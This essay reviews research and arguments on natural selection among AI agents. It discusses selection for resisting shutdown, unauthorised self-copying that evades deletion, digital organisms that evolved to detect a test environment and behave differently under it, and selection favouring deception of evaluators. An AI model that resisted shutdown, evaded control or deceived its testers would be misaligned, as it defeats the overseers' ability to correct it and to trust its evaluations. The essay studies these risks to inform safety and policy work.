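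Suppose half of a population of AI agents resist shutdown, and these agents leave 1.2 successors each while the others leave 1.0. We set z to 1 for agents that resist shutdown and 0 for the rest. Average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance between fitness and z is 0.05, so selection raises the share of agents that resist shutdown by 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%.

If developers also remove the trait from 10% of the carriers' successors, the second term is −0.06/1.1, or about −5.5 points, and the share falls to 49.1%. A fairly small amount of redesign can therefore outweigh a 20% fitness advantage.

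If the developers repeated this redesign every round, the carriers' share would settle at 40%, because average fitness falls as carriers become rarer, which increases their advantage over the average. To eliminate the trait, the developers would have to remove it from more than a sixth of the carriers' successors every round.

The equation is a form of bookkeeping that holds for any population in which we can trace successors to their predecessors. It doesn't specify which traits raise fitness, so predicting that AI systems will become selfish requires a separate argument that selfish ones will leave more successors.

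### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition will weaken the safeguards people try to impose.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear, although no lion is trying to spread its genes. Hendrycks says that an AI that leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly in the same sense, without intending to. *An Overview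 of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, even counts it as selfish when an AI helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to interpret.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies will want agents with different goals and restrictions, which provides variation. New systems will resemble old ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. People will adopt and imitate some systems more than others. He compares this to the history of web browsers: Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

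He then gives reasons to expect selfish agents to do better. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will do better whenever it can profit from an undetected crime. Similarly, if an operator can easily switch off one system but relies on another so much in daily work that removing it would be very inconvenient, the second will probably last longer, even if neither has survival as a goal.

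Hendrycks supports his second premise with a trend of developers giving up understanding for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than Deep Blue, and learned other games too, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't expected.

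Hendrycks thinks people will give up oversight in much the same way. If an agent has written good advertisements for a year, its employer may stop checking them, then ask for whole campaigns, and eventually let the agent use bank accounts and hire staff. Companies that refuse will lose business to those that agree. If AI systems develop other AI systems, many generations could pass in minutes, with little human influence on any of them. He therefore doesn't think it would be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, since less altruistic systems would outcompete them.

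His broad definition of selfishness makes the first premise easier to defend but weakens the conclusion. Spreadsheets replaced some clerks because managers found them useful, and they would have disappeared if managers had stopped buying them. An AI that spreads because people choose it may do a lot of harm, but we can infer little about its values from its success. Inferring selfish values from selfish behaviour requires selection that favours systems for overcoming people's choices. The example of the system that is hard to switch off comes closest.

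### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. But they argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of the term. Lewontin's conditions cover any process with these features, including dog breeding, while the evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes from the wild, where nobody decides which animals reproduce.

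Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the most typical cases, organisms inherit their traits from one or two parents, with small random changes, and succeed or fail because of those traits. AI development is less typical because engineers borrow ideas from rival systems and often make large changes at once. Most importantly, engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change, and they choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice more important than the source of the changes, since a breeder who starts from random mutations can still end up with the animals they want.

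People usually count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. People selected many dog breeds for meekness and obedience, and often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked humans. This selection satisfies Lewontin's conditions just as well as the evolution of wolves does, but it favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are currently in the same position as these dogs. GPT-4, for instance, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models.

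They stress that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing effectively. The result depends on what the breeder wants and can detect.

Competition between companies could still lead to outcomes that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite strong economic and national competition. Passengers prefer safe airlines, and regulators and courts punish dangerous ones. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses, and that engineers understand it less well. But they point out that farmers bred useful plants and animals long before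 anyone knew about DNA, although some experiments went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. Passengers choose safe airlines because they would die in a crash. But the owner of an agent that breaks the law without getting caught may profit while other people are harmed. Customers will then select against dangerous behaviour only if the law holds them liable for it, which requires someone to notice what the agent did.

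Another objection is that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks was trying to explain. For natural selection to produce it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair criticism of the evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because an agent could acquire a motive for deception in other ways, such as instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich set aside.

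If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, Boudry and Friederich say the systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They concede that they would expect many generations of real Darwinian competition to produce systems that seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off. They add that even feral systems might not evolve blindly, since intelligent ones could plan their own successors. But this would not help people much if the systems designed those successors to suit their own goals instead of human ones.

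### When breeders select for intelligence

Müller, Szathmáry and Steels, who warned that evolvable AI could be dangerous before it reached human-level intelligence, also argue that people could lose control even while they are still doing the breeding. Their paper, *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It calls controlled breeding the "breeder" scenario and open competition the "ecosystem" scenario. According to the abstract, selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems.

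*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that breeding livestock for milk or meat didn't affect people's ability to control which animals reproduced, but that breeding AI for intelligence may reduce it. A cow bred for milk is no better at opening gates, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a system that is better at solving problems may also be better at getting around its restrictions.

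This is a good reply to the comparison with dogs, but it doesn't show that control will weaken. Developers also select for obedience, and a more intelligent system can understand its instructions better. The outcome depends on whether the system's ability to escape grows faster than the developers' ability to detect and correct attempts. Comparisons with domesticated animals can't settle this, because nobody has bred an animal that could plan against its breeder.

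The three researchers add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of a program, and a security team deletes 99% of them. One copy in ten thousand has a change that reduces its chance of deletion to 50%. The survivors then copy themselves until there are a million again, and the team repeats the deletion. The share of copies with the change is about 0.5% after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three.

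This effect depends on the number of copies as well as the strictness of control. With only a thousand copies, probably none would have been resistant, and the team might have deleted them all within a few rounds. This is one reason to stop unauthorised copying early. The HUN-REN release recommends centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems and says this control must be complete.

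Its example of danger without intelligence is the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms, because they could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design.

Boudry and Friederich, however, see design as a reason to expect less selfishness, because a designer need not favour whatever spreads best. Both views can be right, since they concern different designers. People who design the changes can select against unwanted traits, but when self-copying systems redesign themselves in an open environment, design may help the best replicators improve faster.

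### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a comment on the paper in PNAS in July 2026, arguing that it overstated how close AI systems were to dangerous Darwinian evolution. He thinks all of today's AI systems are fully domesticated, though he does not dispute how hard feral systems would be to eliminate. In his longer essay in Quillette, he noted that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

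Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. If customers then gave the system a hundred million tasks a day, it would fail disastrously about a hundred times a day on average.

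Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?*, an essay on his own site, that breeders have nearly always selected animals by outward traits, without knowing anything about the underlying genetics. This shows that people can shape common behaviours without understanding their causes. The argument is weaker for rare failures, though. A dog that turns vicious once in its life can hurt only the people nearby, while a developer may deploy millions of copies of a model that all share the same flaw.

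Müller and colleagues also worry that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern benefits the moth's genes because moths with better patterns leave more offspring. In his view, fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future, so what looks like deception is only an imitation of deceptive people.

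But developers use customers' reactions when deciding what to keep in the next model. A habit of misleading customers in ways they like could therefore spread, even though no individual model gains anything from it. Hendrycks gave a similar example, in which an AI gets adopted because it appears more useful than it is. The behaviour is still linked to its spread, though more loosely than in moths. People can also lose money just as easily when a model only imitates deception as when it really deceives them.

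Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The researchers accept that this ability did not evolve. Copying alone isn't enough to meet Lewontin's conditions, because the copies may all be identical.

Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so their practical disagreement is mainly about systems that people still control. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that policy should address the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution also does harm. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He accepts that a narrower version of the principle may make sense for irreversible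 catastrophes.

Boudry is also somewhat reassured because parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less deadly. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them. AI systems that compete with people for electricity and computers would have a similar reason for restraint only while they needed people to maintain the supply.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't enforce it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

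- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- whether rewards, market performance, survival or something else selects among the variants
- whether it has access to an outside environment, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

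They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model variants, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. The limits in their letter include no numerical threshold for when a system has become too evolvable. The ancestry records could help set one, because they contain much of the data the Price equation requires. A regulator who counted each variant's successors and measured a trait such as resistance to shutdown could estimate whether selection was favouring that trait and whether redesign was offsetting that selection.

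### An experiment with a simulated market

A company can control every copy of its agents and still pay attention to only one of their traits. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created a small version of this situation in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with every task. In each round, they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

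Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt with some variation.

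Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules. In a neutral control condition without money, the program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with variants of other randomly chosen agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market and use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The average agent began far from both targets and would have lost more than 200 units per round in either market.

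| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The evolved prompts help explain the results. In the accuracy market, they included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one prompt described the agent as "a silent calculator", and others included instructions not to show any reasoning. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

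Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Some of the improvement in the accuracy market could therefore come from rewriting rather than selection, although accuracy there ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there despite any increase from rewriting, an effect that belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

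Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although no rule mentioned it. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, because the model is more likely to get a sum right when it writes out the steps. Agents that saved money by skipping the steps also made more mistakes, so the covariance between accuracy and fitness was negative. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this case because the link was already well known. A company that selected its agents for low cost might also change other traits, such as caution, and have no reason to check for it.

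Real customers would probably stop paying for a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time, so the result is more relevant to work that customers can't or don't check. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. It is also an example of breeding rather than open competition, since the program did all the copying under rules people had written.

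The experiment provides little evidence about values. All the agents shared the same weights, which never changed, and the silent calculators made mistakes because their instructions forbade them to show their working. They may have been just as inclined to answer correctly as their ancestors. Giving them a tool that did the arithmetic without using any tokens would help test this. If they used it and got the answers right, selection would have changed how they worked without changing what they were trying to do. If they ignored it and guessed, that would suggest their aims had changed too, though replacing the prompt might undo even that.

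## When selection favours cooperation, and when deception

The agents in the simulated market never interacted, so selection could change only how they calculated. When agents share a food supply or a workplace, they affect one another's success, so selection can also shape how they treat each other. Whether it favours cooperation or deception depends largely on who benefits from an agent's help and whether anyone can check the agent's claims.

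### Hamilton's rule

Biologists distinguish cooperation from altruism. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* defines cooperation as help that raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, and altruism as help that lowers the helper's fitness. Altruism is harder to explain because an animal that gives up offspring so that others can have more should pass on fewer copies of the genes that made it altruistic.

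In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread anyway if the help tends to reach other carriers of the gene. According to his rule, altruism becomes more common when

rb − c > 0

Here c is the fitness the altruist loses and b is the fitness the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 0 for strangers and 1 for clones.

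Suppose that an animal that shares a meal has one fewer offspring, and the recipient has four more. Between full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, the sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so sharing spreads. With a relatedness of 1/5, the sum is −0.2 and sharing dies out. Between strangers, whose relatedness is 0, no gain to the recipient can make up for the sharer's loss.

Hamilton's rule applies to anything that passes on copied traits, including software. Two running copies of one language model have identical weights, so relative to a rival model their relatedness is 1. If selection acted on competing families of self-copying agents, we would expect members of a family to make large sacrifices for one another. They might therefore work well together, but one copy would be a poor supervisor of another.

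### Robots that share food

Biologists can rarely measure b and c in living things. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem by evolving simulated robots and setting b and c themselves. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 connection weights, and one of the network's outputs determined whether, for each item, the robot kept a reward of c or gave the other seven a reward of b to share equally.

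The researchers controlled relatedness by filling the groups with clones. A group of eight clones had a relatedness of 1, a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot averaged about 0.75, and a group of eight robots picked at random had a relatedness of 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations for each combination over 500 generations.

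Altruism became common whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots shared about half of their food on average, but the share varied widely between populations, as expected from chance alone.

This is a stronger test than it may seem, because Hamilton's original argument assumed that genes have small, independent effects. In these robots, about 40% of single mutations changed performance by more than a quarter, and a mutation's effect often depended on other genes. However, the task gave each shared item the same value no matter how many others the group shared. In nature, the value of help often depends on who else is helping, and the experiment did not test the rule in such cases.

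*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found a similar contrast with robots that foraged in pairs and had no memory. Helping rose to high levels in ten runs with clones as partners, but stayed very low in ten runs with unrelated partners, where robots helped even less often than they would have by accident if they could not see their partners.

Unrelated agents may still cooperate when they have no selfish alternative. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 review, describes an earlier experiment in which large tokens took at least two robots to push and rewarded the whole group, while small tokens rewarded only the robot that pushed them. When the arena contained only large tokens, robots evolved to cooperate to push them. When it contained both kinds, related robots pushed the large tokens and unrelated robots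 mostly pushed the small ones.

Hamilton's rule predicts behaviour, and leaves open what a more capable agent would want.

### Selection for moral preferences

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences would survive among agents that choose rationally. In their model, agents meet in pairs, act on their preferences, and reproduce according to the payoffs they receive. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to an agent that does x while its partner does y. The favoured agents maximise

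(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first part is what the agent actually gets, and the second is what it would get if its partner did the same. κ (kappa) is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only as they would want everyone to act.

The value of κ that selection favours depends on how agents meet. When a few newcomers enter a large population, the index of assortativity, σ (sigma), is the extra chance that an agent meets its own type because meetings are not random. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if each type meets only its own. For full siblings who inherit a rare trait from one parent, σ is 1/2. Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality, κ, equals σ.

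A rare newcomer that does x among residents who all do y meets its own type with probability σ and a resident with probability 1 − σ. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), which is the formula above with κ = σ. Residents who maximise this payoff already do what would work best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents get 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 point each if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When an agent's partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent whatever its degree of morality, and defecting is worth

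5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ

The two are equal when κ, the agent's degree of morality, is 1/2, so an agent cooperates with a cooperator once κ reaches that value. A purely selfish agent always defects.

This threshold assumes that the agent must either cooperate or defect. Alger and Weibull's 2012 working paper of the same title also lets agents cooperate with some probability. With these payoffs, agents begin to cooperate occasionally when κ passes 1/4, cooperate two-thirds of the time when it is 1/2, and always cooperate only once it reaches 2/3. Full cooperation is harder to sustain because occasional defection does little harm. If both agents defect 1% of the time, they rarely do so together, and each loses only about 0.01 points on average. If only one agent defects 1% of the time, it gains 0.02 points on average.

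The theorem has demanding assumptions. The population is very large, and paired agents face the same choices and payoffs and cannot choose their partners. They also act as if they know how common each type is. Above all, their preferences are hidden, so an agent cannot tell which type it has met.

If agents could see each other's preferences, an agent could gain more from a reputation than it loses by keeping it. For example, someone dividing a sum of money will offer more to a person known to reject unfair offers even when rejection leaves both with nothing. Earlier work that Alger and Weibull review found that selection usually leads away from pure selfishness when preferences are visible, even if agents meet at random. Software agents might be able to read one another's code or choose whom they deal with, so Alger and Weibull's theorem may not describe them well.

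The theorem also predicts nothing about agents that work alone. If an agent's payoff does not depend on what others do, every degree of morality leads to the same choice, so selection favours none of them over the others. Even where morality does affect choices, the theorem predicts an agent's conduct more reliably than its motives, as does Hanson's argument about agents that want descendants.

### Deception in robots and digital organisms

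Deception becomes possible when agents react to what they observe of each other. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, evolved robots that could emit blue light and see it with their cameras. Within a few generations, the robots could find the food in their arena but still emitted light at random. Because they gathered around the food, most of the light came from there, and other robots could use it to find the food too.

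This was bad for the robots already eating, because only eight could fit around the food and robots had to push one another aside to feed, according to National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. By the 50th generation, robots were much less likely to emit light near the food than elsewhere. After about 500 generations, according to Discover's article of the same title, around 60% never emitted light near food, while around 10% usually did. About a third were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third avoided it.

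Some robots probably kept emitting light near food because hiding the light no longer helped them much. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, fewer robots followed it, so a robot lost less by revealing its position. Deception of this kind can weaken the selection that produced it while some honest signallers remain.

Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, have evolved to behave deceptively in a researcher's test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes the case. Charles Ofria, one of the contributors, wanted to prevent a population of organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while,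 then started to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so they appeared harmless during the test and copied quickly afterwards. When he gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting organisms that were faster than their ancestors.

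The collection contains 32 anecdotes, which the organisers chose from 90 submissions because they were surprising. It shows that selection can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does.

The robots and digital organisms can deceive without intending to. A robot can avoid shining near food if its food sensor switches off its lamp, without representing the other robots or what they believe. A digital organism needs only an instruction to stop copying when it receives a certain input. Selection removed the robots that shone near food and the organisms that kept copying when they received that input, and the remaining ones look as if they had planned to mislead somebody. Their behaviour fits the biological sense of deception that Boudry illustrated with the moth's wings.

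Researchers who looked inside these systems for a plan to deceive would find none, but their test results would still be wrong. Changing the test can expose this unplanned deception. The first organisms to pass Ofria's test relied on one set of inputs, so changing the inputs exposed them, and their descendants had to evolve another method. An agent that intended to pass tests, however, might work out how to beat a new test the first time it saw it.

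### AI systems that design their successors

Mutations in digital organisms are mostly small and random, but AI systems that designed their own successors could make large changes on purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process as a tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. The program itself determines these probabilities, so people cannot set them directly. People do control fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to a program's descendants, so the model describes breeding rather than open competition.

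In the simplest biological models, average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. This is called Fisher's fundamental theorem. But when mutation is frequent, a very fit organism whose mutated offspring mostly do badly may lose to a less fit one. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that this can happen.

In Harris's model, fitness can even fall to zero, for example if the tree has only one branch and every program along it designs a successor slightly worse than itself. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the growth rate per generation that a program's descendants can sustain. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, the first program's line will have tripled in size, but the second's will have grown about 58-fold.

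Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if two conditions hold:

1. Fitness has an upper limit.
2. Every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

Locked copies, which no longer design anything new, preserve each success even if a program's other successors are worse. The fittest locked lines eventually outgrow everything else and make up nearly the whole population.

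A weaker condition is that every program has a chance of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of fitness is at least η times the maximum, and fitness may keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can remain a large part of the population even with locking.

Harris then supposes that people judge AI systems partly by their real capability and partly by impressions that the systems can manipulate. A system's total fitness is the sum of the contributions from capability and deception. If both of his conditions hold, selection drives both contributions to their highest reachable values, because only a system with the most of each can have the highest total.

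A small reward for deception is enough to make it spread. Suppose two lines of programs are equally capable and earn 10 units of computing power for their ability, but one earns an extra unit by misleading its evaluators. If the deceptive line starts as one program in a thousand, it will make up half the population after about 73 generations.

The result assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If deception took resources away from useful work, selection might settle on less of it. But capable systems may also be better at deceiving people, in which case selecting for capability alone would also select for some ability to deceive.

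Harris suggests allocating computing power by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. He accepts that reward hacking would continue, but claims that selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators.

Ofria's experiment suggests this remedy is weaker than it sounds. His test was automatic and measured exactly what he wanted to know, but selection still favoured organisms that behaved differently during the test. Objective criteria also leave out qualities that are hard to score, such as honesty and good judgement, so those qualities could decline the way accuracy did in the token market.

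The programs in the model do not communicate, combine their code, or adapt to what people do, and these omissions could matter. A deceptive system, for example, would benefit from watching its evaluators. High average fitness also offers little protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

Selection for convincing people can produce misleading claims much faster than one might expect from Harris's long-run theorem. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in competitive settings. In a sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models were instructed to remain truthful and the training did not directly reward lying. Because the audiences were simulated, the percentages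 may not carry over to real audiences.

### Cooperation among language-model agents

Selection can also act on the strategies that language-model agents pass on to one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which one agent could give up some of its resources so that another received twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. The most successful agents stayed for the next generation, and new agents based their strategies on those of the agents that stayed. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet accumulated much more than populations running on GPT-4o. Both models are from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the result shows that the same selection rule can lead to different social behaviour depending on the starting model.

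In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) changed what agents competed for. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a small grid where they could gather food, trade and attack one another. Each agent used up some food every turn and died when it ran out. In two runs where agents used up two units per turn, they made 76 and 85 attacks, and only three or four agents survived each run.

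In another version, agents competed for mates. Eight agents could offer to reproduce, and eight others could accept or refuse. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns. They attempted to reproduce 17 times, had three offspring, and sent eight messages. Pasichnyk suggests they saw no point in attacking potential mates.

With hundreds of moves in each run, the gap between 76 attacks and none is probably not due to chance. But the mating version had only one run, with a smaller grid and fewer turns. Agents in the survival version could not send messages, so we can't infer anything from their silence. Agents used up two units of food per turn to stay alive in both versions, so the difference is harder to attribute to a weaker threat of starvation.

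Pasichnyk also reports that moderate hardship encouraged trade. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when they needed two units per turn to survive, 29 when they needed five, and 8 when they needed seven. However, the seven-unit game ended after 20 turns, while the others compared here lasted 60. Its agents traded about twice as often per turn as those who needed two units, so the drop from 29 trades to 8 mostly reflects how quickly they died.

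The agents' underlying model never changed, and each game began afresh. The experiment therefore shows how an already trained model responds to different incentives, but gives little evidence about which values many generations of competition would produce. It does suggest that people who set up a group of agents can change how the agents treat each other by changing what the agents compete for, without retraining them.

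### Kindness towards outsiders

Humans do not carry copies of artificial agents' weights, so our relatedness to these agents, in Hamilton's terms, is zero, and selection would not favour an agent that made sacrifices for us. Alger and Weibull's theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it concerns agents from one population who face the same choices.

When people decide which systems to copy, an agent that helps people increases its own fitness, so its help is cooperation rather than altruism. Selection will favour this help for as long as people keep that control and can tell real help from the appearance of it.

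Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, offers a more hopeful possibility based on convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both have streamlined bodies because both need to swim fast. Similarly, any intelligent social beings might adopt the norms that cooperation requires, since a group without a rule against killing its own members is unlikely to last. AI systems may also have a head start because they absorb human values in training. Sekatskaya adds that people have extended their moral concern from their own tribe to all of humanity and to animals.

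But a rule against killing members of the group does not protect anyone outside it. Many human societies have forbidden murder at home while praising killing in war. Sekatskaya's argument depends on agents living in a society where cooperation continues to benefit them, and it is hard to know whether humans would remain part of that society if AI systems no longer needed them.

Evolved cooperation can benefit outsiders by accident. In some of Waibel and colleagues' groups, seven clones lived with one unrelated robot. When a clone shared its food, the unrelated robot received as much as every other robot, because the clones had no way to treat it differently. Selection for helping copies had produced a general habit of sharing. Similarly, a disposition to help people could survive in AI systems as a by-product of a broad disposition to help.

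Such kindness is most likely to last when agents cannot easily tell outsiders from their own kind. An AI system could easily tell a person from a copy of itself, so under open competition, agents that helped only their copies would tend to replace those that helped everyone.

AI systems may also be able to change their values much faster than evolution could. Sekatskaya considers the objection that an AI could delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people. She replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Someone who cares about babies would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they would not want to become a person who might harm them. An AI that really cared about people might refuse to delete its concern for the same reason.

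This is a good reply when the agent already has the right values. The same reasoning leads a paperclip-maximising machine to protect its goal. The reply offers no protection against an agent that has behaved well only because doing so was useful, and it does not prevent selection among many agents. If one agent in a million deleted its concern for people, and this made its line grow 10% faster per generation than the rest, its descendants would make up half the population after about 145 generations, even if all the others refused to delete theirs.

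This would happen only if deleting a moral sense were an advantage. If other agents could detect the change and refused to work with anyone who had made it, the agents that kept their moral sense might do better. That would protect humans only if the agents' shared morality already included us.

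## How evolved and trained agents think

Agents with opposite values may think in much the same way. A chess program, for example, can search as deeply for ways to lose as for ways to win. We therefore can't infer much about what an agent wants from how it thinks, but knowing how it thinks helps us predict how it will pursue its goals. An agent that plans toward a single goal and an agent that acts on a set of habits may earn the same score in training, then behave very differently in a new environment.

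### What a competent agent must know

In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. People now use the term more loosely, and according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it also covers video generators and learned simulators. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Many systems that handle a wide range of tasks have no component designed as a world model.

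*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with broad enough abilities must have learned a model of its world. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, makes no random choices, and takes goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

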